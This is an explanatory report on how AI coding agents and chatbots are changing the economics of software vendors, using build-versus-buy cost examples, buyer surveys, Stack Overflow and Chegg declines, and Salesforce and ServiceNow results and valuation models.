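Before AI, building its own program would have cost the company $157,000 more than buying one, but now building would save it $23,000. The vendor can keep the company as a customer by cutting the subscription price 11%, to about $192,000. The company would then keep using the same program and wouldn't be counted as a lost customer, but the vendor would earn 11% less from it because the company could have built a replacement.

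The vendor will offer the discount only if it believes the threat, and an experienced vendor may know better than its customer how much upkeep will cost. If upkeep costs a quarter more than the company expects, building would cost $220,000, and the subscription would be the better deal.

In this example, cheaper code can save the company at most another $20,000, but cheaper upkeep could save it much more. If AI agents halved upkeep costs, building would cost $139,000 and the vendor would have to cut its price by 36% to keep the customer.

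Checking AI-built software is also still laborious. Malo and colleagues report scores for nine recent models on Vibe Code Bench, a test in which a model builds web applications from short descriptions. The applications passed 86% to 92% of the functional tests on average. At 92%, an application with 25 functions would have two that didn't work, and somebody would have to find them. The models also work in a prepared environment, and the test doesn't measure security or maintenance.

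### Which systems customers can most easily replace

The balance between these costs varies widely between systems. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) sorts business applications into four kinds by how complex they are, how specific they are to one company and how heavily regulators oversee them.

| Kind of system | Examples | How far AI shifts the choice toward building |
|---|---|---|
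| Commodity utilities | Internal tools, simple reports, basic workflow automation | A long way |
| Custom systems that set a company apart | Customer-facing features, automation of the company's own processes | A long way |
| Regulated standard systems | Financial reporting, health records | A little |
| Mission-critical systems of record | Core banking, company-wide accounting, supply chains | Hardly at all |

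Klotz relies partly on an old rule of thumb that 60–80% of a system's lifetime cost comes after the first version, in operation, maintenance and improvements. If that is right, free code would cut the lifetime cost by only 20–40%. Code makes up more than half of the pre-AI total in the example because the comparison covers just three years. AI agents can do some of the later work, but Klotz expects security, quality control and adaptation to new requirements to still need people.

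The cost of failure explains much of the difference between the first row and the last. The $20,000 in the example could represent a 10% chance of losing $200,000. If the program ran a bank's accounts and a failure would cost $2 million, the same 10% chance would mean an expected loss of $200,000. The total cost of building would return to $373,000, what it was before AI made the code cheap. In regulated industries, the company would also take on legal responsibility for a system that a certified vendor now documents and audits.

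A customer can also keep the core of a vendor's product and replace only parts of it. Klotz thinks this is more likely than customers abandoning packaged software entirely, which some investors feared in early 2026. For example, a company might keep its accounting system but build its own reports and extensions. That would still hurt a vendor that planned to grow by selling such extras to existing customers.

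Two things limit how many companies will build their own software. A company can't build anything, however favourable the costs, without people who can direct AI agents and judge their work. Vendors can also use AI to add features faster, which raises the standard that an in-house version has to meet. Klotz derived the four categories from economic theory and has not tested them on companies' decisions. They also reflect what coding agents could do in early 2026.

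### What buyers report

Many companies have chosen at least once to build software instead of buying it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people at organisations around the world, which the consulting firm McKinsey carried out in May and June. Among those whose organisations regularly used AI, 32% said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because its own staff could build what it needed with coding agents.

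The share was 41% in technology companies, 39% among hospitals and other healthcare organisations, 19% in insurance and 17% in the public sector. A hospital can build its own staff dashboard and still buy its patient-record system, so healthcare's high figure doesn't necessarily contradict Klotz's expectation that regulated organisations will keep buying. Only 47 healthcare respondents answered the question, so the true healthcare share could easily be anywhere from 25% to 53%.

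The 32% figure doesn't measure how much money vendors lost, because a respondent thinking of a $50-a-month add-on counts the same as one thinking of a system worth millions. Tinkoff and colleagues also didn't establish whether the home-made tools worked or are still in use.

Programmers mostly describe modest projects. In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions, 13,338 respondents who build software in-house described what they make. According to Malo and colleagues, 77.3% build small scripts and 63.0% build internal tools for their team, while only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. Those respondents chose to take part and many don't make purchasing decisions, so neither the 18.6% nor McKinsey's 32% can be used to correct the other. Malo and colleagues suggest asking the question again by 2028. If agents keep improving and the share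 stays near 18.6%, that would be evidence against the idea that companies will replace much of the software they buy with software they build.

For example, the product team at the software company Lucid looked at commercial tools for researching customer accounts, then built its own, called Archie, which uses the team's data. Lucid says the team then had to deal with usage costs, code review and security, and was unsure how much maintenance the tool would need.

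Other buyers are keeping their existing software but hesitating to add more. In interviews for the data company YipitData's *AI Early Adopter Series*, one finance executive said that AI let the company "maintain what we have without growing." Others said they now ask whether AI can solve a problem before they sign a multiyear contract. The interviewees were early adopters of AI, so most companies are probably less cautious about buying software. Still, their answers fit the McKinsey survey well. A vendor could keep nearly all its customers and still grow more slowly if they declined extra products.

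### What buyers spend and install

US spending figures show no sign of a general shift from buying software to building it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis divides business investment in software into packaged programs, custom programs from outside suppliers, and programs that companies write for themselves. Malo and colleagues report that packaged software rose from 46.3% of the total in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%.

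But these figures would miss some of the software that companies build themselves. The Bureau values in-house software by what companies pay their developers, so if ten developers use AI agents to write twice as much software, the figure doesn't change. Spending on packaged software also rises when vendors raise their prices, even if they sell nothing more. And the figures stop in 2025, when coding agents first became widely available. They are good evidence that companies had not abandoned packaged software by then, but they only weakly indicate how much software companies were building themselves.

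Buyers have barely changed how they pay for software either. Kharazian's *The death of SaaS has been greatly exaggerated* examined contracts that customers of the spending platform Ramp had signed with more than 200 established vendors, including Salesforce, Adobe and Oracle. Per-seat contracts made up 65–75% of spending, flat subscriptions 20–30% and usage charges only 4–6%. None of these shares had moved much in 12 months. Even at Adobe, which sells credits for its AI image tools, 99% of bills were for seats.

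A customer that cuts its seats from 1,000 to 600 still pays entirely by the seat, so Kharazian's percentages can't rule out the loss of users that worries investors. But they show that vendors had not yet replaced seat revenue with charges for AI. Meanwhile, most American businesses have added AI as an extra expense. Ramp Economics Lab found that 56.8% of the businesses in its index were paying for it in October 2026.

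Malo and colleagues compared commercial products with open-source alternatives using install counts from Homebrew, a free tool that many programmers use to install software on Apple's Mac computers. Yearly installs of Notion, which companies use for notes and project planning, rose from 6,140 in 2019 to 60,782 in 2026. Installs of AppFlowy, the open-source alternative, reached only 2.4% of that.

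Bruno did far better. It is an open-source alternative to Postman, a program for testing how pieces of software communicate, and its installs rose from almost none to 75,820, or 54% of Postman's. Postman's installs still more than doubled over the period, from 63,350 to 139,258. Some of Bruno's users might otherwise have chosen Postman, and others may have installed both. Bruno is also a weak example of AI-made competition because it existed before ChatGPT.

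Programmers are more willing than most people to try free software, so Bruno's success might not carry over to other kinds of customers. Homebrew counts installs, not paid licences, so a program's count can hold steady while its paying customers negotiate lower prices. Homebrew also has no record of the tools that companies build privately, which are the ones McKinsey asked about.

Free copies can attract far more interest than their usefulness justifies. The seven Adobe clones belong to the larger Craft suite, which also aims to replace Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint, the design program AutoCAD and the audio program Pro Tools. Malo and colleagues followed the suite's 12 applications through their first 12 days in public. In that time the suite grew to 2.6 million lines of code and 30,928 automated tests. At least 61% of the changes credited an AI tool.

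More than 2,000 outsiders reported problems or requested features, and 876 submitted changes. The project's files had more than 4 million downloads, but that count includes automatic updates and supporting files, so far fewer people must have tried the programs. According to the project's own roadmaps, the median application is 50% ready for real work, with a range from 38% for the AutoCAD replacement to 62% for the Adobe Illustrator replacement.

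The Craft suite is good evidence that AI agents and volunteers can produce a huge amount of code quickly. It can't show whether anyone cancelled a subscription, or how long the second half of the work will take. It is also an unusual case, which Malo and colleagues chose because it was so fast and visible. A company building a tool for its own use wouldn't have hundreds of volunteers to help.

### Stack Overflow and the market for answers

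Customers can sometimes use a general AI assistant instead of a replacement program. Malo and colleagues looked for open-source alternatives to QuillBot, a tool for rewording text, and found none that had appeared since coding agents arrived. One likely reason is that a general assistant can reword a paragraph on request, so nobody needs to build another tool for it. The same assistant can answer a programming question, explain a homework problem or draft a product description.

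New questions on Stack Overflow fell by 99.1%, from an average of 112,934 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. They had already fallen by 36.7% between 2017 and 2022, before ChatGPT was available. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* attributes part of the earlier decline to video tutorials and to friendlier discussion groups on Discord and Telegram. Techzine reports that many users also blame hostile moderators.

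If questions had kept falling at the pace of those five years, the site would still have received about 77,000 in September 2026. The earlier trend therefore explains only a small part of the collapse. AI's direct effect is harder to separate from the further decline that a shrinking community causes. Programmers answered questions partly because many people would read their answers, so they had less reason to answer as the number of questions fell.

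Estimates differ on how much ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow in the first months after its release. The most cited estimate, repeated in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026), is that activity fell by about 25% within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Another team compared different parts of Stack Overflow and put the average decline at 14%.

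*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such estimates. It compares 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical help, on subjects such as law, personal finance and computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%.

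Repeating the calculation for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, often produced "effects" as large as the published ones. An existing decline can look like an effect of ChatGPT. For example, posts in communities that exist to satisfy idle curiosity fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been shrinking by roughly 18% a year.

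So the 25% drop for Stack Overflow may include some decline that would have happened anyway. The 99% drop over four years is too large for a steady decline of the usual size to explain. The Reddit result also comes from ChatGPT's first six months, when relatively few people used it and it made more mistakes, so it is poor evidence about what people do now.

Easy questions have declined fastest on Stack Overflow. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) classified the site's questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, and intermediate ones fell from 53.3% to 35.1%, so the advanced share rose from about 13% to 58%. The number of advanced questions has still fallen steeply. At 13% of the 2022 total, there would have been nearly 15,000 a month, and by September 2026 the site was receiving fewer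 than 1,000 questions of any kind.

Stack Overflow was a classic network-effect business, since more people with answers attracted more people with questions. Its network protected it well against new forums, which started with no users, but gave it little protection against AI models, which can answer questions without a community, partly because their developers trained them on what such communities had written. New York's taxi medallions similarly gave their owners little protection against Uber.

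The company has nevertheless found other ways to make money. Sherwood News reports that its annual revenue has roughly doubled since ChatGPT's release, to $115 million, while its annual loss has fallen from $84 million to $22 million. It licenses its archive to AI developers and sells companies a private version of its question-and-answer service with AI features. According to The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*, its owner, Prosus, has still written off 68% of the purchase price. If hardly anyone adds to the archive, it will become less valuable as programming languages change.

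Use of Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages, keeps growing, but Koren and colleagues quote its creator as saying that visits to its documentation have fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue close to 80%. Projects like Tailwind find many of their paying customers among people who read the documentation, and AI agents use the toolkit without a person reading it. A company that depends on visits to its website can therefore lose income to AI while its product becomes more popular.

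### Homework help, freelance work and IT services

Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, has lost paying customers quickly. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.5 million, 40% less than a year earlier, and it expected $38 million to $40 million in the fourth. EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) attributes the fall to weaker traffic to its website, which reduced subscriptions. Some students have deliberately switched and now take their questions straight to a chatbot. Others may not have chosen to switch, but see an AI-written answer at the top of a search page and never reach Chegg.

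Duolingo, a phone app that teaches languages, grew over the same year, although it too looks easy to replace with a chatbot that speaks every major language. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the app's daily users rose 29%, to 64.9 million, and its revenue rose 13.7%. A likely explanation is that Chegg's customers wanted an answer, while Duolingo's want something that keeps them practising every day. A chatbot can give an answer in seconds. It can also set language exercises, but the learner has to remember to ask for them. Duolingo's revenue is growing much more slowly than its use, though, so users' loyalty hasn't made them equally willing to pay.

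Freelance marketplaces have lost business more gradually. Malo and colleagues compared the second quarter of 2026 with a year earlier at the two best-known marketplaces. Fiverr's active buyers fell by 21.9% and its marketplace revenue by 15.5%, while the average buyer spent more. This would be expected if people with small jobs, such as a short translation or a simple logo, turned to AI first. Fiverr's management blamed AI for lower traffic and for weaker demand for the work that is easiest to automate.

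Upwork, where clients often hire freelancers for longer projects, lost only 4.1% of its active clients, and the value of the work it handled fell by 3.6%. It also reported growing demand for AI-related work. Both marketplaces sell many kinds of services and depend on the wider economy, so their accounts can't show how much of the decline AI caused. A study by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, cited by Malo and colleagues, provides better evidence. It found that demand for freelance work that AI can easily automate fell relative to demand for work that needs manual skills.

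IT services companies, which write and adapt software for large organisations, fall between freelancers and software vendors. Klotz expects growth in two kinds of building, custom systems and extensions to standard packages such as those from SAP and Salesforce, and IT services companies are exposed to both. A client that uses AI agents to write an extension may still need the package but not the contractor. Van der Veken, a senior partner at McKinsey, writes that many business leaders who used to assume they needed an outside partner to move quickly with AI are now asking what it would take to build the tools themselves.

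American software investment figures fit this expectation only loosely. If packaged and in-house software together made up 60.3% of the total in 2022 and 62.9% in 2025, then custom software from outside suppliers fell from 39.7% to 37.1%. But in-house software also lost share, because packaged software grew faster than both, so the figures don't show clients taking work from contractors to do themselves.

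### Why substitution went further outside business software

The build-or-buy comparison helps explain the pattern. Suppose a student pays $20 a month for homework answers and asks 30 questions. With a free assistant, the student has nothing to write, move or maintain, so B, M and U are all zero. If the assistant gets two more questions wrong each month than the paid service, and each mistake wastes $5 worth of the student's time, switching saves $20 a month but wastes $10 worth of time. The student could also keep the subscription for difficult subjects and drop it in the summer.

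For the company with the $216,000 subscription, those costs total $143,000 instead of zero, even after AI has made the code cheap. Most of that is upkeep, because the company needs the program to work every day for years, whereas a homework answer only has to be right once.

A single answer is also much easier to check. A programmer can run the suggested code to see whether it works, and someone who needs a stock photograph for a web page can tell at a glance whether an AI-generated picture will do, though they may still prefer a real photograph where authenticity or copyright matters. A company can't check a payroll system at a glance, because the system may have a fault that appears only when an employee changes tax status mid-year.

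Individuals can also switch more easily than companies. A student or programmer can try a chatbot without asking anyone and return to the old service if the answer is poor. A company has to wait for contracts to expire, retrain employees and get its security department's approval. This slows substitution even where AI is good enough, so part of the gap between Stack Overflow and Salesforce may narrow with time.

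People also buy some things that a general assistant doesn't supply. Reddit's advice communities may have held up partly because people wanted to hear from others who had been through the same trouble, though Ibrahim and Zaki couldn't settle this with their data. In business software, such things include a vendor that accepts responsibility when something breaks and a shared record that thousands of employees and other programs rely on.

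A lot of software lacks these protections. A screen recorder or a PDF editor holds little of the customer's data, an employee can check its output immediately, and a failure wastes only a few minutes. In these respects, such products are more like homework answers than payroll systems, even though they are sold as business subscriptions. Investors who treat all software companies as equally exposed, or equally safe, ignore most of what determines whether a customer can leave.

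## What company accounts show about growth, retention and margins

Most companies have kept their business software, but customers can keep a product and still pay less for it. Sellers' accounts should eventually show whether that is happening. Salesforce and ServiceNow are useful cases because both sell mainly to organisations and publish figures on the contracts they have signed. In autumn 2026, both reported more revenue than analysts had expected, but their shares fell sharply because both forecast slower growth in contracts.

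### How a weaker advantage would reach the accounts

A software company that is losing its advantage should see it first in the contracts it is negotiating. New customers sign smaller deals, and existing ones ask for discounts, fewer seats or shorter terms. Then some of them don't renew. Revenue slows later, because customers keep paying the old price until their contracts end. Profit margins may hold up longest, since managers can cut costs to protect them.

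Retention is the share of existing business that a company keeps. The simplest measure is the renewal rate, the share of expiring contracts, usually by value, that customers renew. Net revenue retention compares what the same customers pay now with what they paid a year ago, so it also falls when they buy fewer user licences or negotiate discounts.

Remaining performance obligations are contracted revenue that a company has not yet recognised, or counted as sales. Companies report separately the part they expect to recognise within 12 months. Investors watch this part closely because it gives an early indication of next year's sales.

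Suppose a vendor earns $900 million a year from three-year contracts, and a third of them expire each 31 December. A cheaper rival appears, and from then on every customer renews for another three years at a 20% discount.

| | Revenue in the year ($ million) | Contracted for the next 12 months | Total contracted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival appears | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| First year of discounts | 900 | 840 | 1,620 |
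| Second year | 840 | 780 | 1,500 |
| Third year | 780 | 720 | 1,440 |
| Fourth year | 720 | 720 | 1,440 |

At the end of the first year, total contracted revenue has fallen by 10%, but the year's revenue hasn't changed. Revenue takes another three years to reflect the whole discount. The vendor keeps every customer, so a renewal rate that ignores price stays at 100% throughout.

Longer contracts can hide the effect of discounts on revenue. If the customers who renew in the first year get the same discount but sign for five years instead of three, total contracted revenue rises to $2,100 million, 17% more than before the rival appeared. Near-term contracted revenue still falls to $840 million, so it is the more reliable measure when contract lengths are changing.

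### Salesforce

Salesforce reported on 2 December 2026 that revenue in the three months to 31 October was $11.63 billion, 13% more than a year earlier. It forecast growth of 8% to 10% for the following quarter. It also expected near-term contracted revenue to grow 9%, while analysts had forecast 11%. The shares fell more than 10% after the market closed (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

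Much of the 13% revenue growth came from Salesforce's purchase of the data management company Informatica in November 2025. Informatica contributed $470 million to the latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $10.26 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025). Without Informatica, revenue would have grown by about 9%.

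| Quarter | Reported growth | Growth without Informatica |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 9% | 9% |
| May–July 2026 | 11% | 6–7% |
| August–October 2026 | 13% | about 9% |
| November 2026–January 2027 (forecast) | 8–10% | slightly less |

Most of the drop from 13% to 8–10% occurs because the year-earlier quarter already included Informatica. The underlying rate had recovered since the summer to its level of a year before.

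Newer acquisitions probably account for some of that recovery. In August, Salesforce (2026) forecast $200 million of revenue by the end of January from Contentful and Fin, two companies it was about to buy. If more than half of that arrives in the January quarter, it will add between one and two percentage points to growth, which would leave underlying growth of 7% to 8% at the middle of the forecast range. But Salesforce tends to forecast cautiously. Its revenue for the October quarter was about 1.5% above the middle of the range it had given in August.

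The forecast for contracts is a more worrying sign. Salesforce expects growth of only 9%, while analysts had predicted 11%, a difference worth more than $600 million in contracts. Analysts knew about Informatica when they made that prediction, so it can't explain the difference. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, told analysts that the seats customers buy for their employees were "durable".

Salesforce's AI sales allow a rough estimate of growth in the rest of its business. Agentforce's annual recurring revenue more than tripled in the year to July, adding a little over $1 billion, or about 2.5% of Salesforce's total revenue. If all of that was additional revenue, the rest of the business, excluding Informatica, grew only about 4%. Its actual growth could be higher, because Salesforce had just widened its definition of Agentforce revenue to include other AI products, and because some customers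 may have paid for Agentforce instead of more seats.

Shares in a company whose older products are growing by 4% are worth much less than investors paid when they expected customers to keep adding seats rapidly, even though the company is not collapsing.

### ServiceNow

ServiceNow is growing about twice as fast, but its shares fell much further. On 28 October it reported quarterly revenue of $4.11 billion, up 20.5%. The shares closed down 26.9% the next day, their largest one-day fall since the company listed in 2012 (Phillips, 2026, *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days*). Near-term contracted revenue had also grown 20.5%, but ServiceNow forecast that this growth would slow to 18.5% in the fourth quarter.

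Two percentage points of near-term contracted revenue is roughly $270 million, but the shares lost about $42 billion of value in a day. No one-year shortfall could justify that loss, so investors must have read the forecast as a sign of slower growth for many years.

ServiceNow's fourth-quarter revenue forecast was probably in line with what analysts expected, though some coverage made it look worse. *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (Moadel, 2026) reported a forecast of about $4.25 billion, below the $4.36 billion analysts wanted, but the $4.25 billion appears to be subscription revenue alone. Adding professional services revenue at its third-quarter level of $118 million brings the total to about $4.37 billion.

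ServiceNow's subscription revenue grew 20.5% after adjusting for exchange rates, the same rate that ServiceNow (2025) had reported a year earlier. Without two acquisitions, growth would also have slowed, to roughly 18%. ServiceNow expected Moveworks, which makes AI assistants for employees, to add about one percentage point to growth in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). ServiceNow (2026) put the contribution of Armis, a cybersecurity company, at about 1.25 points.

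| | ServiceNow's subscription growth, July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported, at constant exchange rates | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Without Moveworks and Armis | 20.5% | about 18% |

Salesforce's headline growth rose by four percentage points in a year when its underlying growth hardly changed. ServiceNow's headline growth was steady, but its underlying growth fell by more than two percentage points.

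ServiceNow's finance chief, Gina Mastantuono, gave two reasons for the weaker forecast. Some customers had renewed in the third quarter instead of the fourth. ServiceNow was also temporarily booking some of the help it gives with large AI deals as professional services, which would take about half a percentage point off fourth-quarter subscription growth.

Early renewals made September's growth in near-term contracted revenue look unusually strong without weakening December's. Suppose a customer pays $12 million a year under a contract that ends on 31 December. On 30 September only three months remain, so the contract adds $3 million to near-term contracted revenue. If the customer renews in September, it adds the full $12 million. By 31 December the figure is $12 million whether the customer renewed in September or December.

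Moveworks is a better explanation for part of the slowdown. ServiceNow completed its purchase of Moveworks in December 2025, so the year-earlier figure in the year-end comparison will already include Moveworks' contracts, and growth will lose the one-point boost. About one point of the forecast slowdown remains, some of which is September's growth returning to normal after the early renewals. If Armis still adds about 1.25 points, the forecast of 18.5% implies underlying growth of about 17%.

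These figures don't show whether any customer left for a rival built with AI. Companies that are spending heavily on AI models may also have less money for other software, and events outside the industry can delay deals. In April ServiceNow's shares fell 17% in a day, a record at the time, even though its first-quarter results, according to Quartz (2026), beat its guidance for every measure of growth and profitability. ServiceNow said then that the war in the Middle East had delayed several large deals and reduced its growth by about 0.75 percentage points.

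### What longer contracts do to the figures

Salesforce and ServiceNow both say customers are signing longer contracts. Benioff said Salesforce had extended contract duration "across all segments and types of contracts". Mastantuono said ServiceNow's average contract was still lengthening, according to 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the results call.

Contracted revenue due more than a year ahead equals total contracted revenue minus the near-term portion. It should grow faster than the near-term portion if contracts are getting longer. The Salesforce balances come from 东方财富网's *赛富时* (2026), which summarizes the company's official filing.

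| Contracted revenue | Salesforce, 31 October 2026 | Growth in a year | ServiceNow, 30 September 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due within 12 months | $33.6 billion | 14% | $13.7 billion | 20.5% |
| Due later | $31.7 billion | about 6% | $16.1 billion | about 24% |
| Total | $65.3 billion | 10% | $29.7 billion | 22% |

ServiceNow's figures fit what Mastantuono said. Salesforce's are harder to reconcile with Benioff's statement, especially because Informatica's contracts should have raised both parts of the total. This may be because Salesforce began offering longer terms only recently and most of its customers have yet to reach a renewal. Salesforce usually signs many of its renewals in the January quarter, so the next accounts will be a better test.

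A customer may sign a longer contract because it is confident it will keep using the software. A company that expected to replace ServiceNow with its own AI agents in two years would have little reason to sign for five. But vendors also give discounts in return for longer commitments, and a vendor that fears new competition has a good reason to offer them. In the invented example, the five-year deal made total contracted revenue look healthy just as prices fell. Neither company's totals show how much customers paid per user or how large their discounts were.

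With longer contracts, trouble takes longer to show up in a company's accounts. A customer that signs a five-year contract in 2026 can't lower the renewal rate until 2031.

### Retention since Morningstar's review

Morningstar cut its software ratings in March 2026 but argued that the companies' accounts still showed little sign of damage. Retention rates had not changed. Annual recurring revenue and contracted revenue were growing faster than recognised revenue, and margins were still rising.

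ServiceNow's retention still looked the same in October. Its renewal rate was 98%, according to Webull's *ServiceNow (NOW) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). A year earlier it was 97%, or 98% excluding one federal agency that had closed.

ServiceNow's renewal rate would miss most of the damage that investors fear, because it is based only on customers the company loses entirely and leaves out changes in price or in the number of users. A customer that renews with 600 seats instead of 1,000 counts as fully renewed. The rate also covers only contracts that came up for renewal in the quarter. Net revenue retention would be a much better guide to whether AI is reducing the number of seats.

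Contracted revenue is less reassuring than it was in March. Salesforce's contracted revenue grew 10% in the October quarter, more slowly than its revenue. ServiceNow's was still growing slightly faster than revenue, but the company forecasts that in the fourth quarter near-term contracts will grow 18.5% and subscription revenue 22.5% to 23%. Revenue growth usually slows after contracts have grown more slowly than revenue for several quarters. One quarter is too short to establish that pattern, particularly when early renewals and acquisitions have distorted the comparison.

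AI products have become a larger part of sales. Morningstar put them at about 1% to 5% of software companies' revenue in March. ServiceNow now expects its AI products to reach an annual contract value of at least $1.7 billion by the end of the year, equal to about 11% of its 2026 subscription revenue. ServiceNow says part of the increase comes from pricing and packaging. When a vendor puts AI into a more expensive edition of a product the customer already uses, some of the "AI revenue" may be money the customer was already paying. ServiceNow's underlying growth fell this year, when it should have risen if AI sales were mostly additional.

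Competition reduces revenue much sooner at companies without long contracts. Students pay Chegg by the month, for example, and its revenue fell 40% in a year. Business software contracts would delay such a fall even if customers had already decided to leave. Timing therefore explains part of the gap between Chegg's accounts and ServiceNow's, though ServiceNow's 98% renewal rate suggests that few of its customers had decided to leave by autumn 2026.

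### Why margins are a poor early warning

Salesforce's operating margin, its profit from operations as a share of revenue, rose from 21.3% to 22.8% in the year to October 2026, while ServiceNow's fell from 17% to 9.5%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) attributes ServiceNow's decline to acquisition costs. Excluding these and other items such as employees' pay in shares, ServiceNow's margin was 32.5%, 1.5 percentage points above its forecast.

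A company's margin can also rise while competition is forcing its prices down. Suppose a vendor has revenue of $1,000 million and costs of $750 million, for a margin of 25%. A cheaper rival forces it to cut its prices by 5%, so revenue falls to $950 million. Managers respond by cutting $90 million from research, sales and support. Profit rises to $290 million and the margin to 30.5%. If the research would have kept the product ahead of the rival's, the company has raised this year's profit by giving up some of its advantage.

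AI makes such savings easier to find. Fortune (2026) reported that ServiceNow expected $200 million of additional savings in 2026 from using AI in its own operations, with no increase in staff. That is about 1.3% of its subscription revenue for the year, so it could have cut prices by that much without losing profit. Higher margins in 2026 may also be temporary, because competition may not yet have forced companies to pass the savings on to customers.

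Economists who study competition often look at the markup, which is price divided by marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Unlike the operating margin, the markup leaves out fixed costs, so cutting research staff doesn't raise it. Companies rarely publish marginal costs, but the gross margin, which deducts only the direct costs of delivering a product, gives a rough idea of the markup. ServiceNow said the gross margin on its AI product, Now Assist, was above 80%. If the direct costs rise in proportion to use, the price is more than five times the marginal cost.

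ServiceNow spends less than 20 cents of each dollar of revenue on delivering its product, including the cost of AI models. That does not fit well with the view that AI developers are already taking most of the profit. It also leaves room for a cheaper rival. An entrant with the same direct costs could charge half as much and still have at least 60% of its revenue left to pay for research and sales. ServiceNow can keep its 80% gross margin only as long as customers have reasons other than price to prefer it.

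Profit per share is even easier to misread. Salesforce's profit per share rose 13% in the October quarter, although its net profit fell 2.5%, from $2.09 billion to $2.03 billion. The company had spent $25 billion buying back shares, which left fewer shares to divide the profit among.

Cash flow is harder to improve by cutting the number of shares, but it varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Salesforce's free cash flow fell 33% in the October quarter after rising 81% in the July quarter. Over the two quarters combined, it fell about 8%. That is weak for a company with rising margins, though the timing of customers' payments could explain a drop of that size.

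Acquisitions can hide what a company spends to defend its position. Salesforce offers its own AI agents for customer service, but it paid $3.6 billion for Fin and agreed in November to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, two companies in the same market. It is also buying Braze, a marketing software company, for about $5.6 billion. These deals may support Teece's argument, since an established company with thousands of customers may be able to earn more from a start-up's product than the start-up could alone. But they may also be what Salesforce has to spend to keep up. Salesforce bought other companies long before generative AI, including the messaging service Slack for $27.7 billion in 2021, so the purchases alone don't show which explanation is right.

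The return on the capital Salesforce has spent would be a better test than its margin. The three deals come to about $12 billion. To earn a required return of 9%, they would have to add almost $1.1 billion a year to profit after tax. If they add less, Salesforce's excess return will shrink even if its operating margin keeps rising.

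## How a company's value depends on how long its advantage lasts

Whether a one-day fall like ServiceNow's makes sense depends on how much of a company's value comes from distant years and on what it would earn after losing its advantage. Two simple models, one in which the company then earns a normal return and one in which it earns nothing, give very different answers.

### When only the excess profit ends

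At a required return of 9%, the invented company's yearly profit of $200 million consists of a normal return of 90 on its capital of 1,000 and an excess of 110. Suppose the company keeps all of the excess for N years and then rivals compete it away at once. The normal 90 continues for ever, and its present value is 1,000, the same as the capital. The company's value is therefore

$$V = 1000 + 110 \times \frac{1-1.09^{-N}}{0.09}$$

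where the fraction is the present value of 1 a year for N years.

| How long the advantage lasts | Value ($ million) | Multiple of yearly cash flow | Below the value of a permanent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | 2,222 | 11.1 | – |
| 20 years | 2,004 | 10.0 | 10% |
| 10 years | 1,706 | 8.5 | 23% |
| 5 years | 1,428 | 7.1 | 36% |
| Already gone | 1,000 | 5.0 | 55% |

Losing the excess profit after year 20 costs shareholders only 10%, because discounting makes profits that distant worth little. Shortening the advantage from 20 years to 10 costs them another 15%. Even if the advantage lasts only five more years, the company is worth over seven times its cash flow.

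Real advantages usually wear away gradually. Mauboussin and Callahan estimate that excess returns in software and services have faded by about 22% a year since 1970, close to the 20% average for all industries. If the invented company's excess profit fades by 20% a year, it would be 110 in the first year, 88 in the second and 70 in the third. These profits have a present value of 110 / (0.09 + 0.20), or 379, which makes the company worth 1,379.

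Mauboussin and Callahan treat excess profits that shrink by 20% a year as equivalent to five years of full excess profit followed by none. Both add up to 550 before discounting, but the shrinking profits arrive later on average, so their present value is 379 instead of 428. The approximation is good enough to show how unusual a 20-year advantage is, since the average high-return company's advantage has been worth about four or five years of full excess profit.

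How long the advantage lasts matters more when a company is growing. Mauboussin and Callahan calculated what a Microsoft share would be worth depending on how long the company's competitive advantage lasts. The market price of about $370 corresponded to 17.5 years. A share would be worth $287 (22% less) if the advantage lasted 10.5 years, $240 (35% less) if it lasted 5.5 years, and $200 if it lasted half a year.

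Part of those losses comes from slower growth, because the calculation assumes that Microsoft's profits grow 11% a year until the period ends and 2.5% a year after that. But it also assumes that Microsoft keeps the profits it already earns and that only the returns on new investment fade. If rivals cut into its existing business as well, even $200 could be too high.

### Why Morningstar's valuations fell by less than investors might expect

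In the middle stage of Morningstar's valuation model, a company's new investment still earns more than the cost of capital. This stage lasts one year for a company with no moat and 10 to 15 years for one with a wide moat, according to Morningstar's *How can you determine what a stock is really worth*. When Morningstar lowered its software ratings in March 2026, it typically shortened this stage from ten years to five and assumed slower growth during it. It left the rest of its software models largely unchanged.

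| | Estimated value per share before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | $300 | $280 | −7% |
| Oracle | $277 | $215 | −22% |
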